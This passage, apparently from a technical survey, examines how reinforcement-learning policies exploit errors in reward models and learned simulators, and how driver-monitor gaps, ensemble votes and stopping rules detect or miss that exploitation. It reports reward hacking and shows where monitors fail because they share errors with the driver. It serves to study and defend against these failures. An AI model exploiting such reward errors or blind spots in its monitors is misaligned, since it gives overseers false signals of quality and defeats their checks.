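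A mistake in the unit would change the size of the gap but not whether the monitor's scores rise or fall. If the monitor's scores should have been 20% larger, the gap would vanish at checkpoint 3 and shrink to 0.58 at checkpoint 4, which would still barely trigger the warning. The monitor's score would still fall at checkpoint 5.

Scoring the same prompts at every checkpoint makes the monitor's changes easier to see. Some prompts get low scores whichever checkpoint answers them, either because they are hard or because the model's constant for them is low. With fresh prompts each time, one checkpoint may draw more of these than another. With fixed prompts, the engineers can calculate the change on each prompt and average the changes, so the differences between prompts cancel. If *c* is the correlation between a prompt's scores at two checkpoints, the standard error of the change is

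$$0.1 \times \sqrt{2(1 - c)}$$

If scores on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.8 between checkpoints, the standard error of the change in mean score drops from 0.14 to 0.06. Getting the same precision from fresh prompts would take five times as many. The fall at checkpoint 5 is then 4.7 standard errors and hard to dismiss, while the rise at checkpoint 4 is 1.6 and still doubtful. Averaging several responses per prompt reduces the remaining randomness from how the policy writes each response. Reusing prompts doesn't correct biases that the monitor has at every checkpoint.

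Human comparisons could confirm the decline, but confirming one this small is expensive. If the scores are in Bradley-Terry units, a difference of 0.3 means that people would prefer checkpoint 4's response about 57% of the time. Detecting a preference that weak with 80% reliability takes about 350 comparisons. Engineers can use the monitor to decide when the comparisons are worth paying for and which two checkpoints to compare.

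### Choosing the patience and the threshold

A stopping rule based on the monitor's peak needs a patience, the number of consecutive declines that ends training. A patience of one is too sensitive for a policy whose quality has leveled off, because if the readings differ only by independent noise, each is lower than the one before it half the time. Two consecutive declines require three readings in descending order, which happens by chance one time in six, and three consecutive declines happen one time in 24. Each new checkpoint is another chance for a false alarm, so a long run needs a higher patience than these figures suggest.

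A stopping rule with more patience stops runs later. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay by simulating a shared computing platform that received 200 training jobs, one after another. About 160 of the jobs trained language models against reward models. In 60% of those, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while in the other 40% it kept improving. The stopping rule received a noisy quality score after every 15% of a run, ended the run after *k* consecutive declines, and kept the best checkpoint.

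With *k* = 1, the rule stopped 127 runs, although only about 96 were going to decline, so around 30 or more of the stops were false alarms. With *k* = 2, it stopped 93, catching 99% of the declining runs and wrongly ending 1.5% of the sound ones. With *k* = 3, it stopped only 57, and with *k* = 4 only two, presumably because most runs finished before four declines could accumulate. Checking every 5% of a run instead of every 15% raised the share of computation saved from 10% to 24%, and checking every 30% cut it to under 1%.

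Noise made the rule miss more declining runs and stop more sound ones. With *k* = 2 and true declines between 0.10 and 0.30, Zhang and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise in each score from 0.01 to 0.12. The rule then caught 70% of declining runs, down from 100%, and mistakenly stopped 14% of sound runs, up from 0. In the main experiment, a rule based on the training loss leveling off did much worse, catching 38% of declining runs and stopping 25% of sound ones.

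These figures come from artificial curves with a clear peak and noise that was independent from one check to the next. The score stood in for a downstream benchmark, and there was no second reward model, so the simulation contained no shared errors. Real monitors will probably do worse. The simulation still shows how narrow the workable range can be. Patience of two was nearly ideal but patience of four was useless, and the difference depended on how many checks remained after the peak.

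Choosing the gap threshold involves a similar tradeoff. In the invented run, a threshold of 0.2 would have triggered a warning at checkpoint 3, when the monitor had just risen by more than four standard errors. A threshold of 1.0 would not have triggered one until checkpoint 5, when the monitor was already falling, too late for early notice.

Wang and colleagues found that how much this choice matters differs greatly between runs. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the gap, averaged over five training steps, passed a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and the planted feature appeared in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the top-scoring responses. Across the 12 combinations, the date moved by only four steps in the run where the policy learned the favored words on HealthBench, but by 142 steps in a run where the policy gradually adopted a favored three-part format.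 Thresholds matter much more when exploitation spreads slowly than when it spreads suddenly. The average for each step also included the two steps after it, so an engineer watching a live run would get the same reading two steps later.

An engineer who saves every checkpoint can recover from a late stop by going back to an earlier one, losing only the computation spent since then, but a false alarm that ends a run for good loses any improvement still to come. This favors using the gap to trigger closer inspection, such as more frequent checks or a round of human comparisons, and stopping only when a monitor's score has fallen on the same prompts at two or more checkpoints in a row. Because even healthy runs have a gap, engineers can set the gap threshold from earlier runs for which they have human ratings.

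There is little direct evidence that stopping early helps in real training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward exploitation to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policies had substantially higher win rates than policies trained against the same kind of reward model without the detector, and they also beat policies restrained by a KL penalty. The detector did not compare reward models, however, so the result supports well-timed stopping but does not show that comparing a driver with a monitor can identify when to stop.

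## Stopping policy training by a vote of dynamics models

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots inside several learned dynamics models and ended each round of training when too few of the models predicted further improvement. Their "real" environment was the physics simulator MuJoCo, so they could measure the true objective, the total reward per episode (the return), whenever they wanted.

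### How a policy exploits a learned simulator

A dynamics model learns from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. Its predictions are good only where there are many recordings. Early in policy training, the policy behaves much like the one that produced the recordings, so its simulated rollouts stay in states that the recordings cover well. Later it takes actions that are not in the recordings, and the model's predictions may be too favorable or too unfavorable. Training reinforces actions whose results the model overestimates and discourages those it underestimates, so the policy drifts toward states where the predictions are too favorable.

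*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a 2018 case in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent did well in the model by extinguishing incoming fireballs, which is impossible in the real game.

Kurutach and colleagues found that testing the policy from starting states it never trained on helped only partly, because the same dynamics model still calculated the returns and made the same errors. A model that overestimates how fast a fallen robot can slide will do so wherever the robot started. When they used one model to train a policy for Swimmer, a simple simulated swimming robot, the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell.

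A second dynamics model can help only if it ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers any two dynamics models that do not order all policies identically and that each give some policies higher returns than others. It proves that if the set of policies is rich enough to allow small changes in every direction, the models rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This remains true when the set includes only nearly optimal policies. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will produce policies that the models rank differently.

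The same paper limits how large the disagreement can be. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of next states. If the discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards, is 0.99, the effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. The models then cannot prefer opposite policies by more than roughly

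$$\frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With δ = 0.001, that is 10 points when the highest possible return is 100. With a horizon of 10 steps, it is 0.1 points out of 10. Small errors can therefore reverse a ranking by a wide margin when rollouts are long.

### Training on several networks at once

Kurutach and colleagues' method, ME-TRPO, assumes that the engineers know the reward function and must learn only the dynamics. It repeats the following steps:

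1. The current policy acts in the real environment for 3,000 steps, or 6,000 for Humanoid, the most complex robot. These transitions join all the earlier ones, with two thirds used for training and one third for validating the dynamics models.
2. *K* neural networks learn the dynamics from this shared dataset. Each predicts how the state will change, and training minimizes the squared error of its one-step predictions. The networks differ only in their random initial weights and in the order in which they see batches of data.
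3. The policy acts in simulated rollouts of 100 or 200 steps. At every step, a randomly chosen network predicts the next state.
4. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update, adjusts the policy using 50,000 simulated steps.
5. After every five updates, each network estimates the return of the new policy and of the old one. The round ends when too few networks predict an improvement, and the method goes back to step 1.

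For the last step, they calculate the fraction of networks in which the new policy does better:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{\eta}(\theta_{\text{new}};\phi_k) > \hat{\eta}(\theta_{\text{old}};\phi_k)\right]$$

Here η̂(θ; φₖ) is the return that network *k* predicts for the policy with parameters θ, and 𝟙 equals one when the bracketed statement is true and zero otherwise. A check passes if the fraction exceeds 70%. The policy may recover after a failed check, so the round continues until 25 updates go by without a passing check.

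Each network compares the two policies on its own scale, so the rule needs no calibration between networks. The rule also doesn't account for the size of each change, so an update passes if four networks predict a gain of one point and the fifth predicts a loss of 50.

On six simulated robots, ME-TRPO performed as well as reinforcement learning without a dynamics model while using about 100 times less real data. However, with one graphics processor, a run took about 10 hours for Swimmer and more than four days for the four-legged Ant, and most of that time was spent training the networks.

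Kurutach and colleagues also compared ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 20 networks. Results kept improving as they added networks, most clearly for Ant and the two-legged runner Half Cheetah, whose dynamics are harder to learn. Each added network both produced rollouts and judged the policy, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stopping rule.

In a separate experiment with five networks, they tried six ways of producing the next state in a rollout:

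- the prediction of a network picked at random at each step;
- a random draw from a normal distribution fitted to all five predictions;
- the mean of the predictions;
- the median of the predictions;
- the prediction of one network that stays the same for a whole episode;
- the prediction of a single network throughout.

Picking one of the five networks at random to predict each step was the most reliable method. Using the mean or median of their predictions did not prevent overfitting, and performance on Half Cheetah declined late in training. Keeping the same network for a whole episode also let the policy exploit individual networks. Random picking probably works better because a policy that exploits one network's errors fails when another network predicts the next step, whereas the average of the five acts as one fixed simulator with its own errors.

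*Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) supports choosing a network at random. To encourage exploration, its method used whichever network predicted the best outcome. These tended to be the networks whose predictions were furthest from the ensemble's average, so the policy exploited the least accurate ones.

### Six ways of deciding when to stop

In the last appendix of the 2018 paper, Kurutach and colleagues kept five networks and the rest of the method unchanged but varied the rule that ends each round of policy training. The six rules used:

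- the policy's return in the real environment;
- its average return in the simulated rollouts that TRPO trains on;
- a fixed limit of 50 updates;
- a fixed limit of 5 updates;
- the return predicted by one network;
- the vote of all five networks.

The appendix presents the results as learning curves and discusses stopping by the real return, by a fixed number of updates and by the vote. Surprisingly, stopping by the real return did not work best. Kurutach and colleagues describe it as over-cautious, because the policy explored too little and the dynamics models were poorly trained as a result. A fixed number of updates worked well when the number was right, but engineers would have to find it by trial. The vote worked well across the robots, and the researchers said that it required no extra tuning. It has its own settings (the 70% threshold, the interval between checks and the limit of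 25 updates), but the same values worked for all six robots.

Stopping on the real return does poorly in this method because the policy collects new data in the real environment after each round. If the policy has begun to exploit the networks' errors, the new data come from the states that the networks get wrong, and the next round corrects them. A policy that stops at the first real decline never visits those states. The result therefore doesn't apply to a reward model that stays fixed during training, or to the choice of a final policy. In those cases no later round corrects the errors, and a direct measurement of quality is the better guide if engineers can obtain one.

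### The arithmetic of the vote

With five networks, three votes make 60% and four make 80%, so an update needs four. Suppose an update is useless, and each network is equally likely to predict a small gain or a small loss. If the networks' predictions are independent, exactly four networks predict a gain in 5 of the 32 equally likely combinations, and all five do in one, so the update passes 6 times in 32, or about 19% of the time. If the networks always agree, it passes half the time.

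The same calculation for other ensemble sizes shows how much the value of extra networks depends on their independence:

| Networks | Votes needed | Useless update passes (independent verdicts) | Useless update passes (identical verdicts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 50% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 50% |

The limit of 25 updates, or five failed checks in a row, makes the difference larger. If the policy has stopped improving and each check is independent of the one before, a round with five independent networks ends after about 10 checks on average, or 49 updates. With networks that give identical results, it ends after an average of 62 checks, or 310 updates. During those updates, the policy can keep moving into states with little data.

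These figures describe updates that do nothing. Whether an update that exploits an error passes depends on how many networks share the error. If the new policy is worse in reality, the update fails when the policy looks better in three of the five networks but always passes when it looks better in four. Adding networks does not help when the error comes from a gap in their shared training data.

### A held-out version of the vote

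None of the networks in ME-TRPO is a held-out monitor, because the policy trains against all of them. Training raises the policy's average return across the networks, while the vote checks whether its return has risen in most of them. The average can rise without most networks showing an improvement, for instance when most of the gain comes from a large error in one network. But an exploit that works in most of the networks raises the average and also passes the vote.

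Engineers could hold networks out by training ten instead of five, using five to generate rollouts and letting only the other five vote. The two groups should keep their roles for the whole run, since a network that has supplied rollouts has already influenced the policy. The voting group would estimate the old and new policies' returns from the same starting states and with the same random noise in the actions, so that luck doesn't affect the comparison. An exploit specific to the first group would fail the vote even if all five networks in that group predicted a gain.

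Training both groups on all the data requires only more computation. Giving each group different recordings would make their errors less alike, but each would have less to learn from. The recordings should be split by episode, because successive steps of one episode are nearly identical. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* (2018) trained each network on a different random subset of the data to make the networks less correlated, but the policy still learned from all the networks.

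Even separate recordings come from the same series of policies, so both groups will lack data on states that none of those policies visited. In ME-TRPO, new data from the real environment can reveal any resulting error after the round ends. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset can't collect new data, and many of them instead subtract a penalty from the reward where the networks disagree.

### Second simulators in recent work

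Published work from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to include a direct test of this held-out version, in which a policy trains in one learned simulator and training stops according to another. The closest is *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), which examines a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh rebuilt the simulator from a released recording of 200 seconds of walking, trained policies in both the rebuilt and original versions, and then ran them in a separate physics model that he had built by hand in MuJoCo.

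The policies from three rebuilt simulators had higher simulated returns (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79) than a policy from the original simulator (2.07). In the physics model, all three fell in every episode, while the policy from the original simulator fell in 10% of episodes. The states and commands in the three policies' simulated rollouts were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the original developers' walking policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the original simulator.

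Singh's physics model was not very accurate either. After 100 steps of replaying recorded commands, its predictions were worse than assuming the robot had not moved. It still exposed the failures, because it obeyed laws of physics that the learned simulators had not captured. He had checked beforehand that the developers' policy could walk in it, and that policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. The study has a single author, covers one robot with one gait, and includes no hardware tests.

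A second learned simulator trained on the same recording would probably have missed the problem. The robot never falls in the recording, so the simulators had no falls to learn from. At most 0.2% of their simulated episodes ended in a fall, even for policies that always fell in the physics model. *WorldGuide* (2026) calls this "success bias" and attributes it to training only on expert demonstrations, which makes a model tend to predict success whatever the robot does.

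Several groups have seen the same optimism in world models, which is the usual name for large learned simulators, many of which generate video:

- *WoVR* (2026) shows a case in which the model generates a successful grasp and the real robot fails.
- In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a robot's actions fail to pick up a cup in a physics simulator, but the world model shows it lifting the cup and emptying it.
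- *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two world models with real robots and found that both made the tasks easier for the policies. The samples were small, with five real attempts for each task and policy.

Optimism alone would not mislead a vote, since each network compares two policies and a constant overestimate cancels. *DreamTrue* (2026) gives an idea of the pattern. It fed 240 recorded action sequences from four policies into different world models and compared the generated outcomes with a physics simulator. For the baseline models, the fitted line was

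$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{true success} + 0.087$$

A policy that always failed would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time, and a true improvement of 10 points would appear as 9.2. On average, the policies would still rank in the same order. However, nobody had trained these four policies against the world models. A policy trained in such a model earns reward for near-misses that the model shows as successes, so the overestimate can grow for that policy.

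Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tracked this kind of failure from one update to the next. He trained a policy entirely inside a learned simulator to control five characters in a team-battle video game, and after each update he tested it in 60 real games on each side of the map. Over two runs, real wins repeatedly rose to about 30 of 60 games on the stronger side and then dropped to eight or fewer within four to six updates. During a collapse, nothing he measured inside the simulator followed the real win rate. Simulated reward had a correlation of 0.23 with it, and no other simulated quantity had a correlation above 0.37 in absolute value. Kills in real games had a correlation of 0.84 with wins, because the policy was learning to avoid fighting.

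Kieto's simulator also shows how much the source of the data matters. An early version predicted the right number of tower captures on its training games, but 1.79 times the real number on new games played by the final policy. There, a version retrained continuously on the policy's recent games predicted 1.16 times the real number. Kieto used the newer version to train the policy, but the two versions would have disagreed about the mistake that favored the policy. A monitor trained on recent real data may therefore catch errors that another network trained on the old data would repeat. Collecting those data requires running the policy in the real environment, which the monitor was meant to reduce. Kieto's whole project used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy.

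Training in a learned simulator often works despite these errors. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained policies in seven world models on two robot tasks and evaluated them all in one separate physics simulator. Every configuration improved on the starting policy but still fell short of policies trained directly in that simulator. In a small test on a real robot, policies from two of the world models made 25% and 30% progress on a task, compared with 10% for the starting policy.

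Engineers who want a second simulator as a monitor also have to choose a good one, and prediction accuracy, the usual basis for the choice, can be misleading. Singh adjusted the original ANYmal simulator with data from his physics model and tested 18 adjusted copies. All 18 predicted the physics better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed to walk. He got better results by running the developers' walking policy inside each simulator and measuring how well it followed its commands and how much the simulator's five prediction heads disagreed. Across the 18 copies and the original, these measures had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84 with how well policies trained in each simulator walked. All 19 simulators derive from the one in which the developers' policy was trained, so the test may only measure how far each copy has moved from it. The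 test also requires a policy that engineers already trust, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

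## How much independence separate seeds, data and pretraining buy

Singh's 19 simulators all derived from one original, and ME-TRPO trained all its networks on one dataset. Reward models usually share a starting point too. Developers build them by fine-tuning a language model already trained on a huge body of text (pretraining), and two reward models built on the same language model can inherit the same mistakes.

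Developers have five main ways to make the two models differ. From the smallest expected difference to the largest, they are:

1. Fine-tuning seed. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. A new one changes the starting weights of the reward model's output layer and the order of its training examples. Both models still start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons.
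2. Fine-tuning data. Each model learns from its own half of the comparisons, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment.
3. Pretraining seed. The developer pretrains the language model again from new random weights, on text from the same source.
4. Pretraining data. The two language models learn from different collections of text.
5. Architecture or developer. The two language models have different designs or come from different companies. In practice, this usually changes the pretraining data as well.

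Controlled comparisons on reward models seem to exist only for the fine-tuning seed and the pretraining seed. The evidence on separate fine-tuning data is indirect, so ranking it below the pretraining seed is partly a judgement. Nobody seems to have changed the pretraining data alone, because studies that compare reward models from different companies change the architecture too.

### Ensembles built on one pretrained network

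Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble shows where its members are wrong. Each member started as a copy of a small version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with a new, random final layer. They then fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons between summaries. Each member trained on a random half of the comparisons, counted double, so any two members had about half of their comparisons in common.

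The researchers hoped to save money by asking people to label only the comparisons on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, but this worked no better than choosing comparisons at random. To find out why, they needed to know the size of each error, so they trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained the ensemble on comparisons labelled by the oracle and measured, for each comparison, how far the ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's and how much the members' predictions varied.

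The rank correlation between error and disagreement was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% (0.36²) of the variation in error. Two reward models of this kind can agree closely on a response that both have scored inaccurately.

Giving the members different samples of the comparisons raised the correlation slightly, but not significantly. This suggests that separate fine-tuning data adds little independence, but the evidence is limited because the samples overlapped and the summaries came from an existing dataset, not from a policy optimized against the ensemble.

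Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained network was the cause. Most earlier successes with ensembles had come from networks trained from scratch, where a new seed changes every starting weight. Fine-tuning keeps each network close to its starting point, so it needs relatively few comparisons, but this also keeps the members alike. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several language models, even if each had to be smaller.

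Reward models fine-tuned with different seeds visibly disagree. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. For the response that people preferred, the median variance of the ten scores ranged from 3.8 on ordinary chat to 5.1 on safety questions, a standard deviation of about two points. Some of this variance came from the arbitrary constant that each model adds to its scores, but the models also disagreed about which response was better, though they did so least often on reasoning questions. This disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all ten models share.

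### Google's test of separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion directly. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The seed determined each model's starting weights and which pages it learned from in C4, a large collection of web pages. No run got through all of C4, so the five models of each size learned from different pages, which is a slightly bigger difference than a new set of random weights.

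They then fine-tuned each of these models five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks:

- TL;DR, in which people had compared summaries of Reddit posts;
- Helpfulness, which used half of a set of 44,000 dialogue comparisons from Bai and colleagues;
- XSum/NLI, in which a summary of a news article should be consistent with the article, and the reward model learned from labels for single examples.

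The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary validation data. The XL models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, 69.2% on Helpfulness and 91.3% on XSum/NLI, and the standard deviation across 25 models was at most 1.2 points for every size and task. Accuracy alone gave no reason to choose one model over another or to expect them to disagree.

The differences appeared when the models were used to select outputs. One reward model picked the best of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses, and the other models scored its picks. Some of those other models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network as the first, and some from a different one.

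| Task and model size | Average score before selection | Driver's score for its choice | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| TL;DR, large | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| TL;DR, XL | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Helpfulness, base | 0.66 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| Helpfulness, large | 0.73 | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| Helpfulness, XL | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

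In every row, models that shared the driver's pretraining seed rated its choices higher than models from other pretraining runs did. For XL models on TL;DR, the driver-monitor gap is 0.25 when the monitor shares the driver's pretraining and 0.53 when it doesn't. Across the six rows, a monitor that differed from the driver only in its fine-tuning seed would have shown 27% to 59% of the gap for a separately pretrained monitor.

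That share rises with model size, from 27% to 47% on TL;DR and from 36% to 59% on Helpfulness. Fine-tuning seeds may therefore matter more in larger models, although the trend may not continue beyond 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The gap between the driver and separately pretrained models remained as the models grew. On TL;DR it was 0.28 for the base models and more than 0.5 for the two larger sizes.

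Even the larger gaps probably understate the driver's errors, since all 25 models learned from the same comparisons and would share any flaw in them. Eisenstein and colleagues made a similar point about Anthropic's 2022 experiment, in which Bai and colleagues trained two preference models on separate comparisons. The underlying networks had been pretrained on the same data, so the measured gap may have been too small.

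None of the scores in the table fell as the number of candidates grew. The average from separately pretrained models was still rising at 64 candidates, where the KL divergence is at most about 3.2 nats. A rule based on a fall in the monitor's score would never have triggered, although the gap was already wide.

The reward models also often picked different summaries as the best. When two XL models chose from 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they didn't. With 64 summaries, the figures were 43% and 26%, while random choices would have matched less than 2% of the time. Policies trained on different models' choices would therefore learn from quite different examples.

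During reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between reward models' scores fell as the policy adapted to the particular reward model that trained it. The correlation was substantially lower for models with different pretraining seeds, and it fell most when a weak KL penalty let the policy move far from its starting point.

Separate pretraining also made the models more useful in combination. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five XL models to choose the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ones from the original policy. The chosen summaries won 90.0% of the time when the five models had separate pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 85.3% with a single model. On Helpfulness, with 32 candidates, the corresponding win rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%.

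The difference was clearer in reinforcement learning. When the researchers cut the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 on TL;DR, using large reward models, the larger judge's score changed as follows:

- with one reward model, it fell from 1.51 to 1.43;
- with the average of five models that differed in fine-tuning seed, it fell from 1.66 to 1.56;
- with the average of five separately pretrained models, it rose from 1.85 to 2.04.

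Even with separate pretraining, the judge's score for the ensemble of the smallest (base) models fell from −0.34 to −0.82 under the same change. On XSum/NLI, both kinds of ensemble helped only a little, probably because all the models led the policy to write very short summaries.

### Two judges with different training

The larger judge was T5-XXL, which Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned on the same comparisons as the smaller T5 reward models. It was more accurate than any of them, with 79.5% on TL;DR. But accuracy on validation data does not show whether it makes the same mistakes as they do on unusual responses, so the researchers added a judge that was not trained on those comparisons.

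The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model. It chose the better of two responses, one from the trained policy and one from the policy before reinforcement learning. Because language models can favor the response shown first, the researchers presented each pair in both orders, drew eight answers for each order and took the majority. They used this judge only for policies trained with XL reward models because it was expensive to run.

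Both judges rated ensembles above single reward models. But PaLM 2's ratings fell more often than T5-XXL's when the KL penalty was weakened. T5-XXL was bigger and more accurate than the driver, yet its high ratings were weaker evidence than those of a model with a different training history. PaLM 2 also has biases, and no human ratings of these policies were available to show which judge was more accurate.

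Some recent work still relies on the weaker kind of judge. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) proposes a reward model that merges several specialized components and compares it with ensembles of four reward models that differ in their random seed. The "gold" model that serves as the judge is a larger Llama 2 model trained on the same preference data as the models under test. Its scores for a policy trained against an ordinary reward model rose and then collapsed, so a judge like this can detect severe over-optimization. It is less likely to detect a policy exploiting a flaw in the preference data.

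### Five habits that the ensembles rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then found five changes that reinforcement learning had made to the policies' writing. The ensembles of separately pretrained models prevented none of them.

On Helpfulness, the policy learned to answer with lists. Lists made up about 8% of responses in the preference data and roughly 50% of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. The share rose as far in policies trained against a single member, for three of the ensemble's five members. Preferred and rejected responses in the preference data used lists about equally often, so searching the comparisons beforehand would not have revealed a bias toward them.

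On TL;DR, the ensemble's policy wrote summaries twice as long as before, and the longest stretch of text each summary shared with the original post also doubled. Here people did prefer slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying in the preference data, and reinforcement learning greatly amplified these preferences.

On XSum/NLI, where the reward was for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, which left fewer details to get wrong. This happened with all five members of the ensemble.

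The researchers' explanation is that ensembles are good at detecting uncertainty in borderline cases, where two responses are nearly equal. Members tend to disagree there because small differences in training decide which response scores higher. Far from the training data, the members can all extrapolate the same pattern in the same direction, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

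Suppose, for example, that the summaries in the comparisons are 20 to 40 words long and the longer ones are a little better. Five reward models each learn to add between 0.045 and 0.055 points per extra word. If a policy then writes 80-word summaries, the models give it between 1.8 and 2.2 extra points for the 40 words beyond the range in the data. If readers find an 80-word summary no better than a 40-word one, every model is wrong by at least 1.8 points, although the models differ from each other by at most 0.4.

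Some errors that reward models share come from the people who label the comparisons. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of the document. The project's researchers thought their labellers, who were short of time, had favored copied sentences as a quick way to be sure a summary was accurate. Every reward model trained on those comparisons would have learned the same preference, whatever its seed.

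### Programs that failed together

Engineers tried to get reliability from separately built systems long before reward models existed. In *N*-version programming, several people write the same program independently, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Some advocates also proposed testing two programs on many cases without working out the correct answers, assuming that an answer was right if the programs agreed. A developer who trusts a driver because the monitor agrees with it makes the same assumption.

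In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been run on several million.

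Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been wrong on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. The joint failures often included programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or computer did not explain them. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program.

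Some of the shared faults came from programmers misunderstanding the same thing. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first failed every test that the second did. Another shared misunderstanding caused fewer joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers, but this made their programs fail together on only eight tests.

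Knight and Leveson suggested two reasons why faults might be shared. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. Testing may also remove the unusual faults and leave the shared ones. Validation can filter reward models in a similar way. Developers discard a model whose unusual errors lower its accuracy on held-out comparisons, but learning the annotators' habits doesn't lower a model's accuracy, because the held-out comparisons reflect the same habits.

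The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Advocates of *N*-version programming criticized it, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing the critics of describing the work inaccurately. The researchers had originally claimed only that several programs together may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that writing several was useless.

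The failure counts support that caution. On about 15,200 tests, or 92% of those with any failure, exactly one of the 27 programs was wrong, so comparing the programs would have exposed nearly all of those cases. But the tests were random and not chosen to break a particular program, whereas training steers a policy toward responses that its driver overrates.

### What current reward models inherit

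Current reward models still carry traces of the base model, the language model from which developers build them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score that each reward model gave to each of a large set of one-word answers.

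One developer built reward models on Gemma and Llama with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". The test was repeated with 54 versions of such questions, half positive and half negative, such as what "the worst thing ever" is. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships relatively higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, which fits the same preferences. In an earlier analysis of the same ten models, the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how differently they ranked words. The pretrained language models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave these words before any preference training.

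To test whether preference data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with identical data and settings. They used 77,000 comparisons from one dataset and, in separate runs, between 13,000 and 106,000 from another. With the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. The gap became small only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both after 100,000. Two publicly released models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

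The choice between the two datasets made little difference to the gap. This is the most direct recent support for the view that the base model is a larger source of difference than the fine-tuning data. A driver and a monitor trained on separate comparisons but built on the same Llama model would probably share its bias toward words about freedom and achievement. A monitor built on Gemma would be biased in another direction, so it could show that the policy was drifting toward the driver's inherited bias.

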